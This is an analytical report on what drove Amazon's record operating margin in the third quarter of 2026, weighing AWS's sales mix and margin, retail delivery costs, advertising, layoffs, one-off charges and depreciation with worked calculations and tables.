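Comparisons with rival clouds are rough because each company defines its cloud business differently. In the third quarter of 2025, operating margins were about 43% for Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment, about 24% for Google Cloud and 34.6% for AWS, according to the companies' own results. Microsoft's segment includes software that customers run on their own servers, and the company does not publish a profit for Azure, the service that competes most directly with AWS. Google Cloud includes Google's office software. Google's cloud sales have since been growing much faster than Amazon's, from a smaller base, with the latest growth at 103% according to a CRN headline.

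### Slower quarterly growth and two large customers

AWS's year-over-year sales growth accelerated, but its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed. The segment added about $3.75 billion of sales in the third quarter, down from $4.65 billion in the second. Management's only explanation was that new capacity arrives unevenly, and 海豚研究 complained that the answer did not address the concern.

The explanation is still plausible. AWS's sales had grown by only $2 billion in the first quarter, so its quarterly gains were uneven before this slowdown. Sales rose 8.9% in the third quarter, and four such quarters in a row would give annual growth of about 41%, in line with Amazon's forecast of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The second quarter's 12.4% increase was exceptional. If the quarterly gains kept shrinking, AWS's share of Amazon's sales would rise more slowly and lift the company's margin less.

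The optimistic funds wanted 43% growth and a 40% margin from AWS, which would have made less difference than the reaction to the results might suggest. AWS would have had sales of $47.2 billion and earned $18.9 billion in operating income, about $1.1 billion more than it did, and Amazon's overall margin would have been 14.4% instead of 13.9%. The shortfall may have affected the share price, but it doesn't weaken the case that AWS was the source of the record margin.

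Customer concentration is a more serious concern. At the end of September, customers had contracted to buy $578 billion of services that AWS had not yet delivered. That is more than three years of sales at the current rate. A year earlier the figure was $200 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). 海豚研究 estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the total.

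In April, when the orders stood at $364 billion, Jassy described them as diversified, saying they were "not just one customer or two customers". But that figure excluded a new agreement with Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic's commitment to spend at least $110 billion over ten years would alone be nearly a fifth of the latest total.

If the two AI companies account for half of AWS's order book, other customers have still ordered about $289 billion of services, more than the entire order book a year earlier. Demand is broad, but a very large part of the expected growth depends on two companies.

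This concentration is a poor guide to the record quarter, because contracted orders do not count as sales until AWS delivers the service. Amazon does not disclose how much of AWS's third-quarter sales came from either company. If Anthropic's minimum commitment were spread evenly over the ten years, it would come to $2.75 billion a quarter, or 6% of AWS's third-quarter sales. Actual payments could be much higher or lower in any quarter.

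AWS's margin could suffer in later quarters if OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay for the capacity it had ordered, because AWS would still own the chips and data centres and have to record depreciation on them. AWS could probably find other buyers while capacity is as scarce as it is now. But anything bad enough to stop one of the largest AI companies from paying would probably also reduce demand from the others, so AWS would have to resell the capacity after the shortage had ended.

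## Delivery costs, advertising and job cuts in the retail business

The retail segments earned $10.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $6.0 billion a year earlier, and their combined margin rose from 4.1% to 6.6%. The $4.3 billion gain is two-fifths of the increase Amazon reported for the whole company. Most of the gain arose because the FTC settlement had lowered last year's earnings by $2.5 billion and severance in the retail segments had lowered them by another $0.3 billion to $1.8 billion. Without those charges, the gain would have been between zero and $1.5 billion.

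### Retail's margin without the charges

North America's operating margin was 7.7%, up from 6.9% a year earlier, excluding the settlement. This is the most favourable comparison for retail, but North America's share of the severance costs lowered the earlier margin. If that share was $0.9 billion, the segment's margin excluding both charges was also 7.7% in 2025, so it did not improve.

The same is true of the two retail segments together. Excluding the charges, their 2025 margin was between 6.0% and 7.0%, depending on their share of the severance. If that share was two-thirds, the margin was 6.6% in both years.

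Prime Day moved out of the quarter, along with some of retail's profit, so a longer period gives a fairer comparison. From April to September 2025, the retail segments earned between 6.3% and 6.8% of sales, excluding the charges. In the same months of 2026, they earned 6.5%, excluding about $0.6 billion of tariff refunds. On these figures, retail's margin changed by no more than about 0.3 percentage points in either direction.

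A flat margin is a decent result for a retailer growing this fast. North American sales rose about 11% from April to September, according to 海豚研究, while total sales at American retailers without physical stores rose 8.3%. Amazon (2026) reported that unit sales grew 15% in the first quarter, the fastest growth since the end of the covid lockdowns. Jassy said that unit growth for the year so far was still nearly 15%, according to *亚马逊财报会*, a translated transcript published by the Chinese news service 财联社 (2026).

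Retailers often gain market share by cutting prices and accepting a lower margin. Amazon gained share and kept its margin while fuel prices were rising. The strongest case for retail as a source of the record margin is therefore that savings on delivery, higher advertising sales and a smaller office payroll paid for growth that would otherwise have reduced Amazon's profit.

### How Amazon makes delivery cheaper

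Cost to serve is what it costs Amazon to store, pack and deliver one unit. Distance accounts for a large part of it. Amazon used to fill many American orders from warehouses on the other side of the country. In 2023 it divided its American network into eight regions and began to stock each region with most of what people there buy. Parcels now travel fewer miles and pass through fewer buildings, so workers unload, sort and reload them fewer times.

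Keeping stock in regional warehouses also helps Amazon put more items in each box. If a customer orders toothpaste and a phone charger that are in the same warehouse, Amazon can send one parcel instead of two, for little more than the cost of sending one item. On an earlier third-quarter call, Olsavsky credited better placement of stock with "higher units per box" and a more productive transport network, Retail Dive reported.

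Fuller routes save money because most of the cost of running a delivery van does not depend on how many parcels it carries. As an illustration, if a van and its driver cost $400 a day, each delivery costs $2.50 with 160 parcels and $2.00 with 200 parcels on the same streets. Growth therefore lowers the cost per delivery if the new orders come from streets where the vans already stop.

Groceries fit this well. Jassy said groceries and everyday essentials make up about half of the units Amazon sells and grew three times as fast as its other retail categories in the third quarter. Same-day orders that include fresh food contain about three times as many units as ordinary orders, according to Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript from a Taiwanese investor site.

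Robots mainly cut the cost of work inside the warehouse. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a site in Kent that uses Hercules robots and packing machines. A Hercules robot slides under a set of shelves and carries it to a worker, who no longer has to walk the aisles. The robotic arm Sparrow picks single items out of bins, and another arm called Cardinal sorts finished parcels.

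Amazon has more than a million robots, but it already had more than a million in October 2025, so this number is poor evidence of an improvement over the past year. Olsavsky said that Amazon doubled its fleet of robotic arms, such as Cardinal and Sparrow, in 2026, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (2026). Amazon has not published what an arm costs or how much labour it saves, so nobody outside the company can calculate the financial effect of the doubling.

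Some of the robots fail. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robotic arms. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the page saying it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep the underlying technology. Jassy said in October that Amazon deploys robots widely only once they meet its cost and efficiency targets.

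The last stage of delivery still depends mostly on people. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) draws on a document that Business Insider obtained to describe Project Tetromino, Amazon's internal plan for delivery stations without manual sorting. The stations may use storage trays from the startup Boxbot that put parcels in the right order for loading a van. The plan was still in development when it became public in August, so it cannot have helped the record quarter.

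### Cost per unit and cost per dollar of sales

Management's main claim about delivery is that the cost per unit is falling for a fourth year in a row. Of the two Chinese accounts of the call, 财联社's translation has Jassy saying that Amazon was on track for a fourth yearly fall, while 华尔街见闻 reported that the cost had already fallen for a fourth year despite higher fuel and transport costs. 财联社's version is more likely to be correct, since the year had two months left.

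Amazon does not publish its cost per unit, but comparing growth in shipping and fulfilment costs with growth in units gives a rough test of the claim. MBI Deep Dives made this comparison for every quarter since 2015. The costs nearly always grew faster than units until the third quarter of 2022, and mostly grew more slowly afterwards.

By 2025, unit sales were no longer growing much faster than shipping and fulfilment costs. Mahoney reported in *Amazon invests $1.9B in delivery partner network as Q3 profits rise* that shipping costs rose 7.3% in the third quarter of that year, to $23.5 billion. Fulfilment expense, which covers warehouses, physical stores, customer service and payment processing, rose 12% to $27.7 billion. Together, these costs rose 10% while unit sales rose 11%, so the cost per unit fell by about 1%. MBI Deep Dives concluded that further gains in retail's margin might be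 harder to achieve.

Fulfilment expense in the record quarter was roughly $30 billion, about 8% more than a year earlier. This estimate subtracts Amazon's other costs from its total costs of $173.9 billion. Cost of sales was about $94.5 billion, technology and infrastructure was $34.8 billion, and marketing was $11.7 billion, about the same as the year before. Administration and other items probably came to about $3 billion. Allowing for rounding and for the lines without exact figures, fulfilment expense rose between 6% and 10%.

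Units probably grew a little faster than that. Assuming they would have grown 15% had Prime Day not moved, and that the event supplied 3% to 5% of units in the 2025 quarter, they grew between 9% and 12%. In the middle of both ranges, fulfilment cost per unit fell by about 2%. At the least favourable ends, it rose by 1%. This estimate excludes shipping, which Amazon books under cost of sales and which higher fuel prices would affect most. Management's claim is therefore plausible, but the fall is likely to be small.

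The lower delivery cost per unit also helped the operating margin less than might be expected, because the margin depends on the cost per dollar of sales. Fulfilment took 18.8% of retail sales in the third quarter of 2025 and about 19% in the third quarter of 2026. Retail sales grew only 6% in the quarter, more slowly than the number of units sold, so the average unit brought in less money than a year earlier, partly because of the shift towards groceries and other cheap goods. A packet of batteries may well cost less to deliver than a pair of headphones, but it also sells for less.

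Shipping and fulfilment cost $51.2 billion in the 2025 quarter, so each 1% cut in the cost per unit saves more than $0.5 billion a quarter, or about a third of a percentage point of retail's margin. Without such savings, the move into groceries would probably have reduced the margin.

Outside sellers paid part of the increase in fuel costs. 海豚研究 notes that Amazon recently added fuel and logistics surcharges to their fees, and that sales of seller services held up better than expected as a result. The surcharges protect Amazon's margin but do not make delivery more efficient. Management expects fuel and long-distance transport costs to hurt the fourth quarter more than the third, and expects the surcharges to cover only part of the increase.

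### Advertising

Advertising sales rose 11% (12% without currency effects) to $19.6 billion. Growth had been 26% in the second quarter of 2026 and 22% in the third quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat's transcript from that time.

Amazon attributes about 8.5 points of the slowdown to temporary causes, but accounts of the call differ on what the figure covers. According to 华尔街见闻, it covers the timing of Prime Day and other short-term factors. 海豚研究 ties it to Prime Day alone, describes it as a drag compared with the previous quarter, and lists the lack of NBA basketball games as a separate cause. (Amazon sold advertising around the games in the second quarter, and there were none in the third.)

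How healthy the advertising business looks depends on whether the 8.5 points refer to year-on-year growth or to the drop from the second quarter. If the temporary causes took 8.5 points off year-on-year growth, advertising would otherwise have grown by about 20%, nearly as fast as before. If they explain 8.5 points of the drop from the second quarter, another 5 or 6 points of that drop have some other cause.

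Over the second and third quarters combined, advertising sales rose roughly 18%, from $33.4 billion to about $39.4 billion. Growth was about 4 percentage points slower than a year earlier, and the date of Prime Day cannot explain the slowdown because the combined period includes the event in both years.

海豚研究 thinks the slowdown will last. It argues that sellers are already paying Amazon close to the most they can afford in commission, delivery fees and advertising. It notes that online advertising as a whole did better than expected in the same quarter, so a weak market is an unlikely explanation. It also expects AI shopping assistants to leave less room for advertisements, since a customer who asks an assistant for a kettle sees fewer pages of search results. Amazon's management counters that outside companies' assistants have not yet hurt advertising, and forecasts growth in the high teens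 for the fourth quarter.

Advertising also carries a legal risk, because the FTC sued Amazon on 31 August, alleging that the company misled advertisers about the pricing and auctions of its Sponsored Ads. Amazon (2026) replied that the average price of a click on its Sponsored Products search advertisements, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, and that a growing share of clicks led to a purchase. If so, most of the advertising growth in those years came from selling more clicks, and further growth would depend on finding more places to put advertisements. Last year's Prime settlement shows that a dispute with the FTC can substantially reduce a single quarter's profit, though this case cannot explain the record quarter.

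### What advertising may earn

Estimates of advertising's profit come from outside analysts, who have to assume a margin. 海豚研究 calls advertising retail's largest source of profit but gives no figure. Meta's margin is a rough guide because the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's operating margin was 40% overall and 49% for its apps alone.

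The table shows what different advertising margins would leave for the rest of retail (stores, seller fees, subscriptions and newer projects). Amounts are in billions of dollars, and all figures except the assumed margins are calculated. The last column excludes last year's settlement and assumes that retail bore two-thirds of the severance.

| Assumed advertising margin | Advertising profit, Q3 2026 | Left for the rest of retail | Margin on the rest, Q3 2026 | Margin on the rest, Q3 2025 |
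|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 7.9 | 2.4 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 9.8 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Advertising makes up an eighth of retail sales. If its margin were about 52%, it would have earned all of the retail segments' operating income, and the rest of retail would have broken even overall. Even at a 30% margin, it would have earned more than half of that income.

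The rest of retail looks slightly less profitable than a year earlier in every row. This result is weak because it depends on how the severance is split. If retail took only $0.3 billion of the severance, its margin excluding the other items improved by roughly half a point. But it is hard to find plausible assumptions under which the stores became much more profitable over the year.

Advertising sales grew by $1.9 billion, which would have added between $0.6 billion and $1.0 billion of profit at these margins. The underlying gain for the two segments together was at most $1.5 billion, so advertising may account for all of it, even though its growth slowed.

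Separating advertising from the stores is somewhat artificial. Sellers buy ads because shoppers come to Amazon, and shoppers come partly because delivery is fast and cheap. A film on Prime Video attracts subscribers and also carries commercials, so the advertising margin depends on how much of the film's cost is assigned to advertising. The table shows how thin the retail margin looks without advertising, but it can't be used to estimate what Amazon would earn if it stopped selling ads.

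### The layoffs of 2025 and 2026

Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts on 28 October 2025 and another 16,000 on 28 January 2026. The 30,000 cuts amount to a little under a tenth of its office staff and do not include warehouse workers or drivers. They reached well beyond the head office in Seattle, and Mahoney found 1,403 of them in filings with the state of California.

Management said that neither money nor AI was the whole reason for the first round of job cuts, according to Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Most of the employees who were cut stayed on the payroll for only a few months after the announcements, so the third quarter of 2026 should show nearly the full saving.

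Amazon has not said how much the job cuts save. A rough estimate is $3 billion to $9 billion a year, or $0.75 billion to $2.25 billion a quarter, which equals 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points of the company's operating margin. This assumes that Amazon refilled no more than a third of the positions, leaving 20,000 to 30,000 empty, and that each had cost $150,000 to $300,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits.

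The severance that Amazon booked in the second half of 2025 came to about $84,000 for each of the 30,000 jobs, which allows a rough check on the cost of each job. If that equals four to six months of pay and benefits, each job cost about $170,000 to $250,000 a year, well within the assumed range.

Amazon cut jobs in all three segments, so only part of the saving belongs to retail. If that part was between half and three-quarters, retail saved roughly $0.4 billion to $1.7 billion in the quarter. The upper figure would exceed the whole underlying gain in retail profit, and it is probably too high because it assumes the highest cost per employee and that Amazon replaced nobody.

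### Reading the expense lines

The job cuts should appear in the expense lines where Amazon records office staff pay. The table compares these with the other lines, in billions of dollars. The 2026 figures come from 海豚研究 where available, and the rest are estimates.

| Expense line | Q3 2025 | Share of sales | Q3 2026 | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sales | 88.7 | 49.2% | 94.5 | 46.8% |
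| Fulfilment | 27.7 | 15.4% | about 30 | about 15% |
| Technology and infrastructure | 29.0 | 16.1% | 34.8 | 17.2% |
| Sales and marketing | 11.7 | 6.5% | about 11.7 | about 5.8% |
| Administration and other | 5.8 | 3.2% | about 3 | about 1.5% |

Marketing expense was flat while the company's sales grew 12%. If it had grown as fast as sales, Amazon would have spent about $1.4 billion more. General and administrative expense fell. 海豚研究 sees the same pattern at Microsoft and concludes that both companies are holding down or cutting spending on everything except AI and other technology.

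These lines are good evidence that Amazon restrained its office costs, but they exaggerate how much, because severance raised the 2025 figures. If a quarter of that $1.8 billion charge was in marketing, marketing expense would have grown by about 4% without it. Amazon also advertised Prime Day earlier this year than last. Most of the fall in "administration and other" is due to the FTC settlement.

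Spending on technology and infrastructure grew by $5.8 billion, or 20%, and was the only expense line clearly above analysts' forecasts. It includes engineers' pay and the running costs and depreciation of Amazon's data centres. Game Industry Library (2025), summarising Amazon's quarterly filing, attributes the previous year's growth in this line to infrastructure spending and severance. Outsiders cannot identify any saving on engineers because the growth in data centre costs more than offsets it.

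### Why the gross margin is weak evidence

Amazon's gross margin, the share of sales left after cost of sales, rose from 50.8% to 53.2%. A rise of 2.4 points can happen at Amazon without any change in its stores, whereas at most retailers it would mean better terms from suppliers, higher prices or cheaper shipping.

Cost of sales consists mainly of shipping, films and music, and the goods Amazon buys for resale. Amazon records almost all the costs of running AWS's data centres under technology and infrastructure, which it deducts after calculating gross profit. Nearly every dollar of AWS sales therefore counts as gross profit, so the growth in AWS's share of sales was bound to raise the company's gross margin.

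AWS's growth explains nearly all of the rise in Amazon's gross margin, and perhaps more than all of it. If all of the company's cost of sales belonged to retail and none to AWS, retail's gross margin fell slightly, from 39.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 39.4% a year later. If AWS's cost of sales was a tenth of its revenue in both years, retail's gross margin rose by about 0.4 points.

Advertising should also have raised retail's gross margin, since it has little cost of sales and became a slightly larger part of retail. But the margin barely moved, which suggests that something else lowered it, most likely higher fuel costs or the shift to groceries.

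### International's weaker margin

International's margin rose from 2.9% to 3.7%, below the 4.5% analysts had expected. The segment's operating income was about $0.36 billion short of the amount needed to reach 4.5%. Currency movements cost it about $0.13 billion, according to 海豚研究, or roughly a third of the shortfall.

The segment's margin hardly improved from 2025, when it was already at least 3.6% excluding severance. Without the currency effect, the 2026 margin would have been about 3.9%.

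Amazon Now, the company's very fast delivery service, may be one reason. Amazon offers it in more than 450 towns and cities worldwide, and orders grew tenfold over the year. A service growing that quickly needs small local warehouses before it has enough orders to fill them, so it probably loses money at first. Amazon doesn't publish the service's results or say how much of it falls in the International segment. However, International earned 15% of retail's profit, and one more percentage point of margin there would have added only $0.4 billion.

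### Jassy's double-digit margin

On the October call, Jassy argued that investors underrate the retail business. *Amazon CEO says retail business is being slept on* (James, 2026) reports that he stressed the stores' progress on a call mostly about AWS and AI. In the Chinese translations, Jassy says he knows of no other retailer with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales that grows this fast at a double-digit operating margin, including advertising.

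The two retail segments had a combined operating margin of 6.6%, including advertising. At a 10% margin, they would have earned $15.6 billion of operating income on their $156.0 billion of sales, $5.3 billion more than they did. North America accounted for $2.6 billion of that difference.

Jassy's figure can be right only for a narrower business than the retail segments in Amazon's accounts. Those segments include the costs of projects that have little to do with shopping, such as Zoox, which develops self-driving taxis, and Amazon Leo, a network of internet satellites. They also include stores in countries where Amazon is still building its business. Without these, the margin could plausibly reach 10% in North America. Reaching 10% for both segments together would require excluding more than $21 billion a year in costs, and Amazon has published no reconciliation showing which costs Jassy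 had in mind.

He also said that the margins of both segments had risen by nearly ten points over the past few years. This figure is more informative because it uses the reported segments, but it starts from the period after the pandemic, when Amazon had built far more warehouses than it needed. Most of the recovery came before 2025, so it explains why a record was possible but little of the rise over the past year.

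The gap between a 6.6% and a 10% margin will matter more as retail grows. Bishop (2026) reports in *Andy Jassy’s prediction* that Jassy expects the stores to reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Sales of that size would earn $66 billion a year at 6.6% and $100 billion at 10%.

### The cost of Amazon Leo

The accounting for Leo, Amazon's satellite network, affects North America's margin. While the network is still in development, Amazon charges most of its costs against profit at once. When it becomes a commercial service, Amazon can capitalise the satellites and their launches, recording them as assets and spreading their cost over their useful lives. This raises operating income in the quarters just after the switch, although the cash spent is the same.

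In February, Amazon told investors to expect Leo's first-quarter costs to be about $1 billion higher than a year earlier. If Amazon had moved $1 billion of quarterly costs from expenses to assets by the third quarter, North America's margin would have risen by about 0.9 points, more than the 0.8-point difference between 6.9% and 7.7%. The company's overall margin would have risen by half a point.

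Amazon has not disclosed how it divided Leo's costs between expenses and assets in the record quarter. D'Innocenzio reports that the $220 billion capital spending budget for 2026 includes satellites, so the company is treating at least some of them as assets. Amazon's capital spending plans already included satellites before the quarter began, so this does not show that a change in accounting treatment lifted the margin. If most of Leo's costs still counted as expenses, they held the margin down, and the stores did better than North America's 7.7% margin suggests.

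## How much of the rise each explanation accounts for

Last year's special charges account for 2.4 of the 4.2 percentage points by which Amazon's operating margin rose. AWS growing faster than retail accounts for about 1.3 points, and a higher margin at AWS for about 0.5. Higher margins in the retail segments added roughly nothing. The 2.4 figure is last year's charges divided by that quarter's sales, and the 1.3 estimate changes little under most tests. The other two estimates are less certain because Amazon has not published how it divided last year's severance among the segments.

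### Mix and rate

Since Amazon's margin is the weighted average of its segments' margins, any change in it has two parts:

Change in margin = sum of (change in sales share × old margin) + sum of (new sales share × change in margin)

The first sum is the mix effect, which comes from a high-margin segment becoming a larger part of the company. The second is the rate effect, which comes from changes in the segments' own margins. The two always add up to the whole change because the product of new share and old margin appears in both sums with opposite signs and cancels.

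For example, AWS's share of sales rose by 4.45 points, which adds 1.54 points to the company's margin at AWS's old margin of 34.6%. AWS's margin also rose by 4.0 points, which adds another 0.91 points at its new share of 22.8%. The table repeats this calculation for every segment, using the 2025 figures from Amazon and the more precise 2026 figures from Xinhua and 凤凰网科技. The last two columns are in percentage points.

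| Segment | Share of sales, Q3 2025 and Q3 2026 | Margin, Q3 2025 and Q3 2026 | Mix effect | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 59.0%, 55.9% | 4.5%, 7.7% | −0.14 | +1.79 |
| International | 22.7%, 21.3% | 2.9%, 3.7% | −0.04 | +0.17 |
| AWS | 18.3%, 22.8% | 34.6%, 38.6% | +1.54 | +0.91 |
| Amazon | 100%, 100% | 9.7%, 13.9% | +1.36 | +2.87 |

The mix column is meaningful only as a total. North America's −0.14 reflects its smaller share of sales rather than poor performance. Its sales grew by 6%, but AWS's grew by 39%. In effect, 4.45% of Amazon's sales moved from segments with an average margin of 4.1% to one with a margin of 34.6%. Multiplying 4.45% by the gap of 30.6 points gives the same total, 1.36.

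Based on the reported figures, North America's rate effect is the largest single item, at 1.79 percentage points, but the absence of the FTC settlement accounts for 1.3 of those points.

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, a shift in sales mix among segments added 0.5 points to the operating margin, while lower segment margins subtracted 0.3 points. A little under half of the mix effect came from retail sales no longer including Prime Day, assuming the event brings in $7 billion of sales.

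### Without the special charges

Excluding the charges, the operating margin rose 1.8 percentage points. How much of that rise each explanation accounts for depends on how much of the $1.8 billion of severance AWS bore, which could be anywhere from zero to $1.52 billion. The table shows both ends of that range and a middle case in which AWS bore a third. Effects are in percentage points and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

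| AWS's part of the severance | Mix effect | AWS's rate effect | Retail's rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| $0.6 billion | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| $1.52 billion | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The mix effect is between two-thirds and four-fifths of the rise in all three rows. The rate effects vary much more, since every dollar of severance assigned to AWS raises its 2025 margin and lowers retail's. The results range from AWS's higher margin explaining half of the rise while retail reduced the company's margin, to AWS's margin falling slightly and retail offsetting the decline.

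Neither end of the range is likely. Severance affected all three segments, which rules out a zero for AWS or North America. Amazon's *NOTES TO CONSOLIDATED FINANCIAL STATEMENTS* for 2025 list fulfilment among the main expense lines that included severance, and most fulfilment costs arise in the two retail segments. This is evidence against AWS having borne nearly all of the charge, but it is not conclusive. The list covers $2.7 billion of severance over the whole year, and the fulfilment part could have come mostly in other quarters. When Olsavsky described the third-quarter charge, he named administration rather than fulfilment. The middle row is a reasonable guess.

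The change in segments' shares of sales would not have produced a record margin on its own. If every segment had kept its adjusted 2025 margin, Amazon's margin would have been 13.3% to 13.5%, depending on how the severance is split among segments. That is higher than in any quarter before April 2026, but lower than the 13.7% Amazon reported for the second quarter. The remaining 0.4 to 0.6 points must have come from a higher margin in at least one segment, and which segment depends on the severance split.

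### Shares of the dollar increase

AWS accounted for 59% of the $10.7 billion increase in reported operating income, North America for 37% and International for 4%. Excluding the charges, the increase was $6.4 billion, and AWS accounted for between 76% and nearly all of it. The 76% figure relies on Olsavsky's remark that International's margin would have risen without severance. Ignoring that remark and assigning all $1.8 billion of severance to AWS would lower its share to 71%.

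If Amazon had grown by 12% and kept its adjusted 2025 margin, operating income would have risen by $2.6 billion. The remaining $3.7 billion of the increase came from the 1.8-point rise in margin.

AWS's own increase in operating income can also be split between sales growth and a higher margin. At its 2025 margin, AWS would have earned $4.5 billion to $5.1 billion of operating income on the additional $13.0 billion of sales, again depending on severance. Its sales growth alone would therefore have accounted for 71% to 80% of the company's increase. This is probably the strongest case for AWS, because it doesn't depend on whether cheaper chips, higher prices or fuller data centres raised the segment's margin.

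### Testing the result

The formula values changes in each segment's share of sales at old margins and changes in margins at new shares, but the reverse is just as valid. Reversing the weights would move about 0.2 points, on the reported figures, from the rate effect to the mix effect. This is the part of AWS's contribution that exists only because its share and its margin rose together.

The reversed version's mix effect uses only 2026 margins, so the severance split does not change it. It is 1.4 points, within the range in the previous table.

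Prime Day is a bigger problem because when a large retail event moves out of the quarter, AWS's share of sales rises even if AWS sells nothing extra, and the formula counts this as mix. Adding back $7 billion of retail sales reduces the mix effect from 1.3 points to 1.1, so about 0.2 points of the apparent effect of AWS outgrowing retail comes from Prime Day's timing. The effect on Amazon's total margin is smaller if the event earns a margin of about 10%, because including its profit would raise retail's margin slightly.

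Two longer comparisons, one over the second and third quarters combined and one over four quarters, include one Prime Day in each year. The table uses the middle severance split throughout and excludes known one-time items. For both longer comparisons, those items include the gains in the second quarter of 2026, and for the four-quarter comparison they also include the extra charges at the end of 2025. The segment figures for the earlier quarters come from Amazon.

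| Comparison | Rise in margin | Mix effect | AWS's rate effect | Retail's rate effect | AWS's share of the dollar increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 90% |
| Third quarter, weights reversed | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 90% |
| Third quarter with Prime Day, at a 10% margin | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 81% |
| Second and third quarters | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 86% |
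| Four quarters to September | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 65% |

Mix accounts for the largest share of the rise in every row, from about half to nearly four-fifths. In the two-quarter comparison, which is the closest, AWS's higher margin would account for as much as mix, about 1.0 point each, if AWS bore none of the severance. AWS also supplied well over half of the additional operating income in every comparison, however the severance is split.

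The size of AWS's rate effect depends heavily on the starting point. AWS's reported margin dropped from 39.5% in the first quarter of 2025 to 32.9% in the second, so the two-quarter comparison starts from a low base and makes the improvement look large. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, AWS's margin fell from 39.5% to 37.7%. The four-quarter test includes both the first and second quarters and shows a modest gain.

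Retail accounts for considerably more of the rise over four quarters. It contributed 0.6 points, or more than a third of the rise, and this figure stays between 0.5 and 0.7 however the severance was split. Most of the gain came in the last quarter of 2025, when North America's reported margin was 9.0%, up from 8.0% a year earlier, and the first quarter of 2026, when it was 7.9%, up from 6.3%.

The claim that retail contributed nothing applies only to the comparison between the record quarter and the same quarter of 2025. Retail appears to have improved over the year, but the test removes only the one-time items named so far. Any other unusual retail cost in late 2024 or early 2025 would make the later improvement look bigger than it was.

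Rounding is a minor issue by comparison. Amazon announced the retail segments' 2026 operating income to the nearest $0.1 billion, which could shift each segment's rate effect by 0.02 or 0.03 points.

### Advertising and AI inside the segments

The formula can only separate what Amazon reports separately, so it treats all of North America as one business with one margin. Advertising slipped from 9.8% to 9.7% of the company's sales, but rose from 12.0% to 12.6% of sales within retail. If advertising earns a 40% margin, this shift within retail alone added about 0.2 points to Amazon's margin. The formula includes that gain in retail's rate effect, which is zero, so the stores and other retail businesses would have lost about as much as advertising added. Assuming a different advertising margin would change both amounts but not their total.

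AI raises the same difficulty within AWS, although its sales can be estimated roughly. Amazon announced in July that AWS's AI business had passed an annual sales rate of $25 billion and was growing by triple-digit percentages. That is about $6.3 billion a quarter, or 15% of AWS's second-quarter sales. Since the business had at least doubled, its quarterly sales were no more than about $3.1 billion a year earlier. AWS's total quarterly sales rose by $11.4 billion over the same period, so AI accounted for roughly 28% to 55% of the growth. Older services accounted for the rest, though some of their growth came from AI customers.

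Amazon doesn't publish a margin for AI, so nobody outside the company can divide the profit in this way. But AI raises Amazon's overall margin if its own margin is above the average for the rest of the company, which is about 14%. An extra $4 billion of AI sales at a 25% margin, for example, would have lowered AWS's margin but raised Amazon's by about 0.2 points. AI could therefore have helped produce the record while being much less profitable than ordinary computing and storage.

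### How Amazon divides shared costs

The segment margins depend on how Amazon allocates infrastructure and other costs. According to the segment note in its 2025 annual report, Amazon also divides fulfilment, technology, marketing and administrative expenses by usage, generally charging each cost to the segment where it arises. Most technology costs, such as engineers' pay, arise in the United States and go to North America and AWS. International may therefore look somewhat more profitable than it would if Amazon charged it a full share of the cost of the software its stores use.

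Amazon also records no sales between its segments. When the stores run a shopping assistant on the company's servers, they take on a share of the cost but pay AWS no profit. At AWS's current margin, an outside customer would pay about $1.63 billion for computing that cost AWS $1 billion. Charging the stores that price would move $0.63 billion of operating income from retail to AWS and leave Amazon's total unchanged.

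Rules for dividing infrastructure costs between retail and AWS do little to distort a comparison between two years if they stay the same. But usage changes in peak periods, which presumably include Prime Day, so moving Prime Day may have shifted some of these costs from retail to AWS in the third quarter. In that case, AWS's underlying margin was slightly better than the reported 38.6%, and retail's was slightly worse than reported.

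Amazon's technology and infrastructure costs were $34.8 billion in the quarter, so even a small change in how they are split between AWS and retail affects the estimates. Moving 1% of these costs from one to the other would change AWS's rate effect by nearly 0.2 points and retail's by the same amount in the opposite direction. Moving 3% to AWS would erase its estimated 0.5-point gain. About $1 billion of extra depreciation on AWS's data centres and chips would also erase that gain, and would lower the company's margin as well.

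## Whether depreciation has caught up with AI spending

Depreciation is still far behind Amazon's AI spending. In the record quarter, the company spent almost five times as much on property and equipment as it recorded in depreciation, by the estimate below. But quarterly depreciation was already about $5 billion higher than a year earlier, and the margin still rose. Postponed costs therefore don't fully explain the record, although later quarters will include much more of them.

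### How profit can rise while cash runs out

Suppose AWS buys $10 billion of servers, starts using them at once and expects them to last five years. Amazon pays the full amount immediately but deducts only $0.5 billion a quarter from profit as depreciation. If customers pay $1 billion a quarter for the computing, and power and staff cost $0.2 billion, the servers add $0.3 billion of operating income in their first quarter, a margin of 30%. Amazon's cash falls by $9.2 billion in the same quarter, and the company needs a little over three years to recover the $10 billion.

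Depreciation starts only when an asset enters service, so equipment waiting in an unfinished building doesn't reduce operating income. A company that buys more equipment every quarter can therefore report rising profit and falling cash for years.

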